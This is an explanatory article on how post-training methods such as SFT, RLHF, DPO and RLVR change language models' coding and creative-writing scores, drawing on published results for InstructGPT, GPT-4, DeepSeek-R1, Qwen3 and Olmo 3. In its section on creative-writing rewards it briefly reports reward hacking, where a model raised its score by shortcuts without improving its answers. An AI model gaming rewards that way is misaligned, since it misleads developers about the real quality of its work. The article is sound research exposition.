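# How RLHF and other post-training choices affect AI performance on coding and creative work

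## What post-training does to a model and how the effect is scored

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they run trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) through the model and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The result is called a base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, in which developers adjust the same parameters using examples of good answers, people's choices between answers, or automatic checks of whether an answer is right. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published one such recipe and its data in *Tülu 3*, because the leading companies mostly keep theirs secret.

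Post-training is much shorter than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. The two training runs that turned it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days. Post-training's share has grown since then. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which documents a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

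People disagree about whether this short phase makes a model better or worse at writing programs and stories. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, because people often use "RLHF", "alignment" and "post-training" interchangeably even though they mean different things. The scores they cite also measure different things.

### Two requests on their way through training

Ouyang and colleagues include two requests that make the stages easy to follow. One is a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. The other is a question about what the list named C is for in a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients.

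The base model, GPT-3, continued the French writing assignment with three more like it instead of writing a story. After the question about the code, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both replies are reasonable predictions, since writing assignments on the web often appear in lists and questions about code are often followed by answer options. A base model can have an ability and still fail to show it when simply asked. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, and it could do both kinds of task with more careful prompting. The researchers chose these prompts to make a point, but they did not select the outputs.

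Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, is usually the first step. Someone writes a demonstration answer to each request, and training raises the probability of every token in that answer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors supplied demonstrations, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. SFT rewards similarity to the demonstration, so a different but equally good story gets no credit. Similarly, a code demonstration with a bug teaches the model the bug unless the developers filter it out first. Ettinger and colleagues had QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, write up to 16 solutions to each of their Python problems and kept those that passed test cases written by GPT-4.1. For ordinary chat requests, they used answers from another model, DeepSeek R1, and could screen them only for faults such as repetition or unfinished reasoning.

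Preference training uses people's rankings of answers instead of example answers for the model to imitate. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes answers, receives a score for each and is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process, called RLHF, rewards a reader's predicted approval for both the frog story and the code, because the reward model takes in a program as text and does not run it. After this training, InstructGPT told the frog story and explained the list C in two sentences, though not quite correctly.

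Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name for training that gives a reward only when the checker confirms the answer. If the coding request asks for the binomial function itself, developers can run the model's code against test cases. Ettinger and colleagues tried two ways of scoring such tests, one that rewards the fraction passed and one that gives 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. The original question about the list C is harder to use in RLVR because a test suite can't grade an explanation.

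Creative writing can't be graded by running tests, as code can, and developers have handled this in different ways. Ettinger and colleagues included open-ended requests in the same reinforcement learning run as code and had an LLM judge, a language model standing in for a human grader, score each reply between 0 and 1. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes leaving general text generation out of the first stage, which focused on reasoning. Creative writing was added later through more SFT, and a reward model trained on human preferences then scored open-ended replies. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that dependable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that the final run used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps. Using them for more steps led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by a shortcut without improving its answers.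 Rewards for creative writing therefore support less training than tests of code do.

The order of the stages is a convention. DeepSeek also trained a version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT.

### The mathematics of preference training

A reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose. Write x for the request, y₁ and y₂ for two answers, and r(x,y) for the reward, a single number that stands for how good answer y is. The Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in their account of RLHF, gives the probability that a person prefers y₁ as

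P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters so that the answers people actually preferred come out as probable winners. That means minimising the average of −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser.

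The formula uses only the difference in reward between answers to the same request. Adding 10 to the reward of every frog story would change nothing, and a reward of 3 for a story can't be compared with a reward of 2 for a program. The model also gives each answer a single reward for all readers. If half of them love a strange ending and half hate it, the fitted difference between it and another ending is near zero, as it would be if nobody could tell the two apart. Readers often disagree; InstructGPT's contractors, for example, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

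With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the language model π that makes the following as large as possible:

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · D_KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and E is the average over requests from the training set and answers drawn from π. The starting model, π_ref, is usually the one that SFT produced, and it stays fixed. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over answers drawn from π of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without the penalty the model may end up giving only a few high-scoring answers.

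This problem has an exact solution. For a single request, let Z(x) be the sum over all possible answers of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), and let π* be the model that gives each answer its own term of that sum divided by Z(x). A little algebra turns the objective into β·log Z(x) − β·D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π equals π*. Hence

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β )

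where ∝ means "in proportion to", the constant being 1/Z(x). Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Take two frog stories that the starting model finds equally likely and whose rewards differ by 1. With β at 1 the better one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. And an answer that starts at zero stays at zero, so the ideal solution only reweights what the starting model could already write.

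In practice, developers take a limited number of steps on a limited set of requests, and what the model learns from one request carries over to others. Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. Many newer recipes drop the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from their reinforcement learning and saw no resulting instability or over-optimisation, and the model could update more freely. Without the penalty, the formula has no finite balance point, and how far the model moves from its starting point depends on the length of the run and the algorithm's limits on each step.

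Direct preference optimisation, DPO, reaches the same objective by another route. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, because it runs over every possible answer. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for one request, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the two language models and the pairs:

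−log σ( β·log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β·log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

Each DPO update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning scores new answers from the model as it changes, so the two methods can produce different models in practice.

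### Safety, helpfulness, skill and the alignment tax

Researchers must choose what r rewards, because the mathematics doesn't specify it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and noted that these aims can conflict, as when a user wants help with something dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for a model that acts as its user intends. They acknowledged that in practice this meant the preferences of contractors mostly in the United States and Southeast Asia, of the researchers who wrote the instructions, and of OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. They ranked helpfulness above harmlessness during training and reversed that order in the final evaluation.

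Post-training can serve three distinct aims. Training for safety and values teaches a model to refuse some requests and to avoid offensive or dangerous content. Training for helpfulness teaches it to do what was asked in a way that people like, and training for skill teaches it to get more problems right. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a pipeline that pursues all three, using 106,000 prompts with replies marked safe or unsafe, 66,000 pairs of replies ranked for helpfulness, and rule-based checks for mathematics and code.

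A method's name doesn't reliably indicate its aim. DPO was developed to learn human preferences, but Ettinger and colleagues used it on reasoning problems without human preference judgments. They took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, assuming that the larger model reasons better. Benchmark labels can be misleading too. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists creative writing benchmarks under "alignment tasks" and coding benchmarks elsewhere, so a better story counts there as better alignment. Even if safety training lowers coding scores, we can't infer anything from that about the effects of RLVR on code or of training on readers' choices between stories.

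The same care is due to the phrase "alignment tax", the capability that a model loses through training meant to make it helpful, honest or harmless. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on some set of general tests, θ_pre the model's parameters before safety training and θ_safe the parameters after. A model that falls from 60 to 57 has paid 3 points. One that rises to 62 has paid a tax of minus 2, which is a gain. Jan Leike, who helped to lead the InstructGPT work, proposed another unit in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*: the extra computing that the trained model needs to win back its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike separates this performance tax from the cost of developing the training and from the delay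 before release. The distinction matters because *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts difficulty of implementation as part of a "safety tax", while most test results bear on performance alone.

Subtracting one score from another gives the size of a loss but not its cause. Sun and colleagues argue that one cause is interference, in which an update that makes the model safer also changes parameters that other abilities rely on. The trade-off improved when they removed the part of each safety update that overlapped with updates for general ability, which is decent evidence that interference causes some of the loss. They also list other possible causes, including the choice of data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmark. Their starting models were "Instruct" versions that had already been through post-training, so their figures measure the effect of further safety training,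 not the full difference from a base model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, finds that studies of the tax measure several distinct things under particular protocols, and it advises against assuming that a loss must occur.

### Four kinds of score

Coding benchmarks can score programs by running them. HumanEval, an old and widely used benchmark, asks for short Python functions and checks each one with tests. The usual metric is pass@1, the chance that a single answer passes. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes, is always at least as high. Lambert and colleagues report pass@10 on HumanEval, while Ettinger and colleagues report pass@1 on its extended version, so their scores are not directly comparable. Tests show whether a program behaves correctly on the inputs tested, but they don't measure whether a colleague could read or maintain it.

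The standard measure for stories is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they are seldom the person who made the request, so they may misread what the user wanted, as Ouyang and colleagues warn. LLM judges are cheaper but can be biased. *DeepSeek-R1* reports asking a model to rank each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled to offset position bias. It also reports keeping preferred and rejected answers to similar lengths, so that the reward model would not simply learn to favor long ones. A model trained on one LLM judge's scores may also do well with another because the two judges have similar preferences.

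Variety is a property of a set of answers. If a model is asked for the frog story a hundred times, each reply might win its comparison even if all hundred tell the same story. Neither pass@1 nor a win rate would detect this narrowing, which researchers call diversity collapse. They measure it by sampling several answers to one request and computing how much the answers differ in wording or meaning. Variety depends on the sampling settings as well as the training. To get more diverse text in its creative writing tests, the Qwen Team penalized tokens that had already appeared.

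Usefulness in real work, such as whether a programmer finishes the job sooner or a writer keeps the paragraph, is the hardest to score and arguably what users care about most. Leike held that standard benchmarks capture it badly, and that on usability the tax was strongly negative for most purposes because a base model is difficult to steer. The customer requests behind InstructGPT support his point about benchmarks. About 57% called for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% for the classification and question answering that public benchmarks of the time mostly tested. Developers fall back on informal judgement. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, asked candidate checkpoints a series of "vibe-test" questions before choosing one.

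### The causal question

Anyone who claims that RLHF damaged a model's writing, or that RLVR improved its code, is comparing that model with one that may never have been trained, built from the same base model but with a different post-training choice. If S(a) is the base model's test score after choice a and S(b) is its score after choice b, the effect is S(a) − S(b), with the base model, the test and, as far as possible, the data and compute held fixed. Released models almost never come in such pairs. Ouyang and colleagues observe that a model's final behaviour depends on the underlying model and its training data, on the fine-tuning data, and on the method. Two products from different companies usually differ in all of these.

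Comparing one model before and after post-training comes closer to isolating a method's effect, since it holds the base model fixed. But the measured difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed, including new data and extra training time. The base model may also have already seen the kind of data used in post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of pretraining, and *Alignment Pretraining* does the same with synthetic text about well-behaved AI. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which the developers had not set out to include.

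Controlled experiments do better, and *Olmo 3* reports two small ones. Both started from 7-billion-parameter models that had finished SFT, and their tests included LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. In one experiment, the starting model scored 67.0. More SFT, on answers from a stronger model, lowered the score to 55.1, while DPO with those same answers as the preferred half of each pair raised it to 72.6. With the same starting model and preferred answers, the direction of the effect depended on the training method together with the rejected answers that DPO requires.

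The other experiment varied which training stages the model went through. SFT alone scored 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, SFT followed by RLVR scored 70.7, SFT followed by DPO scored 75.1, and SFT, DPO and RLVR in sequence scored 73.4. RLVR raised the score by about three points after SFT alone and lowered it by nearly two after DPO. These are single runs, and the researchers filtered the RLVR problems separately for each starting model, so a gap of two points may be noise. If the pattern holds, RLVR's effect on coding depends on the training that came before it.

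## What developers found when they tested models before and after

Developers can compare a model before and after post-training more easily than anyone else because they keep checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and can run the same test on each. Some publish the results. The comparisons from 2022 and 2023 are dated because they tested models far weaker than current ones, but much of the argument over the alignment tax developed around them.

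### InstructGPT, 2022

Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to compare models' answers to requests from customers whose data was not used in training. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those from the full-size GPT-3. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, favored InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who ranked its training answers.

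Part of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 came from how the researchers prompted GPT-3. When they added a few examples to GPT-3's prompt to make it follow instructions better, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. In the Bradley–Terry model, those win rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the better prompt closed about half the gap without any further training.

It is hard to tell how much of the result concerns creative work. The paper's figure of 57% for open-ended generation and brainstorming covers the requests used for the reward model, not the test set, though the test requests came from the same source and probably had a similar mix. "Generation" is also a broad label that could include advertisements as well as stories, such as the paper's example about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. Because the 85% figure combines all categories, it is good evidence that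 people preferred InstructGPT on a mix heavy in open-ended writing, but weak evidence that the model wrote better stories.

The training data mattered as well as the method. The researchers also fine-tuned the full-size GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Both models also did slightly worse than the version of GPT-3 given SFT on the contractors' demonstrations. All of these models started from the same base model, and the three SFT versions differed mainly in their data.

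RLHF lowered scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and on French-to-English translation. None of these public benchmarks tests code. To reduce the losses, the researchers mixed pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning, using eight pretraining examples for every scored answer from the model. This reduced the losses on every benchmark and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, with little change in what contractors preferred. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below GPT-3's. The researchers had used SQuAD and DROP to choose the strength of the mixture, so the results on those two tests are, if anything, likely to overstate how well it worked.

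A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model did not work as well as mixing pretraining text into the training. When the researchers raised β, the weight on that penalty, to 100 times its usual value in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered and the reward dropped sharply. This may be because the penalty averages over requests from the training set, which are much less varied than pretraining text. It keeps the model's answers to customers close to the old ones but does not directly limit changes in its answers to DROP questions.

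### RLHF on code models of different sizes, 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic directly tested how RLHF affects coding performance. They fine-tuned language models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters, on Python code from GitHub. They then gave these models the same RLHF as their chat models, based on crowdworkers' judgments of which replies were more helpful or more harmful. The crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code, and the team used no human-written demonstrations, so new coding data can't explain a change in the coding scores.

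On HumanEval, RLHF lowered pass@1 for the small models and raised it for the large ones. The results omit the 3-billion-parameter model because its reinforcement learning was unstable. Because RLHF narrows the range of answers a model gives, the researchers worried that sampling settings that suited one model might put the other at a disadvantage. They therefore tried ten combinations of settings on the 52-billion-parameter models and used the best one for each model at each k from 1 to 100, and the RLHF model scored higher at every k.

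RLHF improved coding only modestly. The base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt included a couple of code examples. RLHF also didn't help when the prompt contained buggy code, which tends to make a model write more buggy code. The researchers presumed that RLHF had helped by improving the models' general ability to follow instructions. The result with code examples fits that explanation, because examples can also show a model what the user wants.

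The effect of RLHF on general tests depended on model size in the same way. The researchers averaged scores on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. With no examples in the prompt, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher after RLHF, while the smaller ones scored lower, in some cases much lower. With examples in the prompt, the large models scored about the same before and after RLHF.

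Bai and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the difference. One is that larger models forget less when trained on something new. The other is that the team collected its feedback with 52-billion-parameter models, so the answers people judged resembled a large model's writing rather than a small one's. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Collecting feedback on the small models' own answers would help, because if the tax remained, size itself would be the likelier cause. The researchers warned that extrapolating from small models alone could be misleading.

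### GPT-4's exams and a small model's losses, 2023

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and concludes that post-training does not substantially change the base model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell, typically by about 5.5 points. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Chance could explain many of these changes, since a score near 75% on a 60-question exam has a standard error of about 5.6 points. The rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a 25-question mathematics contest, amounts to three more correct answers. These results don't show that RLHF helps chemistry and hurts economics. The average is more reliable, though it would hide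 real gains and losses that cancel out.

The test format made a tie more likely because every prompt contained worked examples with explanations and answers, which showed even a model that only continues text what to produce. This is a fair way to test knowledge, but it removes much of the benefit that instruction training gives users who ask without providing examples. OpenAI did not compare the two models on free-response questions because its sampling method probably favored the trained model, so the comparison includes no essays. It also includes no coding exam. Multiple-choice scores rose by 5.5 points in AP English Literature and fell by 4.5 in AP English Language, but those questions test reading rather than writing.

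University researchers found a clearer loss the same year in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*). After SFT on chat data, they used a simple form of RLHF. The model wrote several answers to each request, a reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those answers before repeating the process. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Commonsense scores rose at first and then fell, so whether RLHF helped or hurt them depended on when the researchers stopped training. The researchers compared scores with those of the model after SFT, not the base model, and they did not test code or creative writing.

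Their best remedy was to average the parameters of the model before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ

Here θ₀ stands for the parameters after SFT, θ for the parameters after RLHF, and α for a number between 0 and 1. Moving α toward 0 recovers old abilities but loses some reward. Averaging balanced abilities and reward better than nearly every alternative the researchers tried, including stopping early and penalizing changes to the parameters. It also beat mixing in pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even when the mix had four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data. The researchers think that sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small to preserve everything the model had learned.

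A refined version uses a different α for the lower, middle and upper layers of the network. Lin and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained with DPO. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and the win rate with GPT-4 as judge from 8.1% to 9.3%. If a model can recover lost ability while its win rate also rises, some of the tax was an avoidable side effect of training, though the method did not remove all of it.

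### DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stage by stage, 2025

By 2025, some developers were publishing scores for several stages of post-training. The table in *DeepSeek-R1* covers five models. R1-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on checkable problems. The other four are checkpoints from the making of R1:

- Dev1 followed SFT on a few thousand conversational examples of reasoning.
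- Dev2 followed reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
- Dev3 followed a second round of SFT, which added writing and software engineering.
- R1 followed a last round of reinforcement learning that used both correctness and preference rewards.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (contest problems) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
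| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code in several languages) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (LLM judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (LLM judge) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero and Dev1 are separate branches from the same base model. Dev1, which had only a small round of SFT, scored far higher than R1-Zero on instruction-following and preference tests. On AIME, a mathematics contest, it scored 59.0 to R1-Zero's 77.9. Dev1 did better on both kinds of coding contest problem but worse on the two tests closest to everyday software work, so a stage of training evidently can affect different coding skills differently.

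Along the main line, coding and preference scores rose most at different stages. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, between Dev1 and Dev2, added 6 points on LiveCodeBench and nearly quadrupled the Aider score. Scores on the two preference tests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, changed little; one rose and the other fell. The second round of SFT raised Aider by another 19 points, which DeepSeek attributes to the code engineering data it added. The last stage added about 25 points on AlpacaEval and 17 on ArenaHard, but only 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the coding gains of this stage marginal, although the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than at any earlier step.

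DeepSeek trained on rewards for correct code as well as preference rewards, so the last column doesn't prove that preference training does coding no harm. The coding gain may have come entirely from the 1,300 steps before DeepSeek introduced the preference rewards. Scores from a checkpoint at that point would help settle this, but the table doesn't include them.

Some of the 17-point gain on ArenaHard probably also reflects the way the model was trained. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers using ArenaHard's prompt format. The final model was therefore rewarded for answers that a judge with instructions similar to the benchmark's would prefer.

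The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives a similar table for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Here, the scores for coding and instruction following moved in opposite directions. The table starts after stage 2, reinforcement learning on reasoning. In stage 3, the Qwen Team used SFT to teach the model to answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Stage 4 was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 tasks. The scores below are for answers with reasoning.

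| Test | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | After stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| Arena-Hard (LLM judge) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| LengthCtrl (length of creative texts) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 |

Over two stages, the model lost 2.7 points on contest programming and gained 12 on following instructions. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialized skill on hard problems, and says it accepted this loss for the sake of versatility. The losses are small enough that noise could explain any one of them, but scores on both difficult tests fell at both stages. When the model answered without a chain of reasoning, its LiveCodeBench score hardly changed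 in stage 4, from 31.1 to 31.3, so any coding loss from that stage appeared only when the model used a chain of reasoning, its strongest mode.

"Alignment tax" describes this loss only loosely, because a developer who cared nothing for safety or values could still want most of the training in Stages 3 and 4. Stage 3 added a product feature, the choice between two ways of answering. Stage 4 rewarded tool use and correct formatting as well as answers that people like.

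The last training stages of R1 and Qwen3 both used reinforcement learning with a mixture of rule-based and preference rewards, but LiveCodeBench scores rose by 1.3 points for R1 and fell by 1.5 for Qwen3. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. DeepSeek kept rewarding correct code during its last stage, while the Qwen Team's listed aims for stage 4 do not include contest programming. If so, a developer can limit such declines by continuing to train the skills it wants to keep, much as OpenAI did when it mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training.

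Neither table shows whether the models' stories got better. LengthCtrl uses creative writing tasks, but it scores only how close the text comes to the requested length. The Qwen Team ran two writing benchmarks on its finished models but left those benchmarks out of its comparison of training stages.

### The argument for a negative alignment tax

Some developers argued from the early results that the benefits of alignment outweigh its cost, because training on human preferences makes more of a base model's existing ability usable at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. In their view, an aligned model is both more useful and safer, so developers have little reason to release anything else. Bai and colleagues called the gain an "alignment bonus". Ouyang and colleagues observed that RLHF made their models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

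The argument is strongest when the baseline is a base model given a bare request. Jan Leike proposed measuring the alignment tax in extra computing. By that measure, InstructGPT's tax was far below zero, because contractors preferred it to a model with more than 100 times as many parameters.

Good prompting narrows the gap between base models and RLHF models. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted base model 71% of the time, so it kept most of its advantage in win rate. On code, Anthropic's base model with a good prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. GPT-4's base and RLHF versions scored about the same on exams, where the prompts also included worked examples. These results suggest that RLHF mostly made existing ability easier to use and added little new skill at coding or exams. That is still very useful to nearly everyone, because few people know how to prompt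 a base model.

The argument is weakest for models already trained to reason. Qwen3-32B was such a model after stage 2, and it had less to gain on hard problems from learning to follow instructions. Further training made it worse at contest programming. The Qwen Team still went ahead with that training, which supports the argument's practical conclusion for a different reason, because a developer may willingly accept a small loss in coding performance to give users a more versatile model.

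R1's scores support the argument less than they appear to. Nearly every coding score rose after Dev1, but DeepSeek was also training the model on code during that period, so the gains are little guide to the effect of learning human preferences. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence because its preference data contained almost no code, but the gain was small and limited to large models. None of these comparisons directly tests the argument on creative writing. The closest is InstructGPT's win rate on a mixture of requests.

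### What else changes between checkpoints

Each step in a stage table changes the data, the training time and often the goal along with the method. Developers made a few attempts to separate these effects in their reports. DeepSeek tested its reward for reasoning in a single language, which it had added because the model mixed English and Chinese. The reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the output easier to read. The main table could not have shown that this reward caused a small alignment tax.

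The Qwen Team compared two ways to continue training its 8-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint, using only mathematics and coding problems. Reinforcement learning raised its LiveCodeBench score from 42.0 to 52.9. Distillation, in which the small model writes answers and learns to match a larger model's probabilities for each token, raised it to 60.3, even though it used about a tenth of the computing. But distillation also gave the small model access to what a stronger model had learned, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

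The result of a training stage also depends on the model it starts with. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) describes experiments, mainly in mathematics, that applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved during pretraining. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. A 6-point gain at one stage of R1 is therefore a poor predictor of how the same training would affect another company's model.

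Developers also decide which tests to run and which results to release. The tables for R1 and Qwen3 leave out the base model, so they don't show the total effect of post-training on code. The Qwen Team built several tests for its own use, including LengthCtrl. OpenAI published exam scores for GPT-4's base model in the one format where it considered the comparison fair. None of this suggests bad faith, and the Qwen Team reported losses it could have left out. Still, a company that finds a large drop in the quality of its model's fiction has little reason to publish it, and outsiders can't test for one without the intermediate checkpoints. The fully open Olmo 3 models are an exception, because anyone can test their published stages.

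## How test format, training data and compute can pass for an effect of alignment

Other studies separate the changes that the developers' stage tables combine. Some vary the test given to the same model, and others apply the same method to different data. They find differences of 10 points or more that don't come from the choice of alignment method. These differences are larger than most of the coding changes between stages of R1 or Qwen3.

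### The wording and format of the test

*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the base version of Meta's Llama3-70B solved 90.82% of the problems and the tuned version 58.15%. With eight worked examples, the scores were 95.37% and 91.51%. The examples raised the tuned model's score by 33 points and the base model's by less than five. Someone who ran only the test without examples might conclude that instruction tuning had removed about a third of the model's ability to solve these problems.

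Much of the gap without examples may come from how the test sampled answers. A problem counted as solved if any of 20 answers was right. The base models started their answers from 20 different first tokens, which produces variety, while the tuned models sampled at a temperature of 0.05, so low that their 20 answers would be nearly identical. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent try will succeed at least once in 20 tries 99.9% of the time, but its chance stays at 30% if all 20 answers are copies of the first.

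The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, while the base models wrote freely and a small language model picked out their answers. Munjal and colleagues left a test with identical sampling for future work and made no causal claim about tuning. Near-identical sampling can't easily explain the whole gap, because the tuned models almost caught up when given examples. Perhaps the examples showed them how to work through a problem in the required format.

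The program that grades the answers can also change the result. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base model with one grader and 0.8 below with another. For Kimi-K2, a much larger model, the tuned version was 0.4 points ahead with one grader and 0.4 behind with the other. Some of the disagreement came from notation, since a grader may count two ways of writing the same fraction as different answers.

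*RuC* (Ayguadé Domingo, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test on code. Models had to restore pieces removed from chip designs written in SystemVerilog, a language for describing circuits, and software checked whether the completed circuit behaved like the original. One prompt format, called fill-in-the-middle, gave the model the code before and after the gap, separated by special markers. The other explained the task in words, as a chat user would.

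| Model | Base, fill-in-the-middle | Tuned, fill-in-the-middle | Tuned, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.2 | 49.2 | 58.9 |
| Seed Coder 8B | 58.6 | 36.3 | 23.6 |

Qwen's tuned version scores 11 points below its base version when both get the fill-in prompt, but only 1.3 points below when the tuned version gets the chat prompt instead. The chat prompt made Seed Coder's tuned version worse, and even with the fill-in prompt it remained 22 points behind its base version. Prompt format therefore explains most of Qwen's loss but none of Seed Coder's. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) also finds that instruction-tuned models mostly did worse at filling gaps but better at completing code when comments explained what it should do. These losses affect programmers whose editors use fill-in prompts, but they are weak evidence of how the same model would handle a request in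 a chat window.

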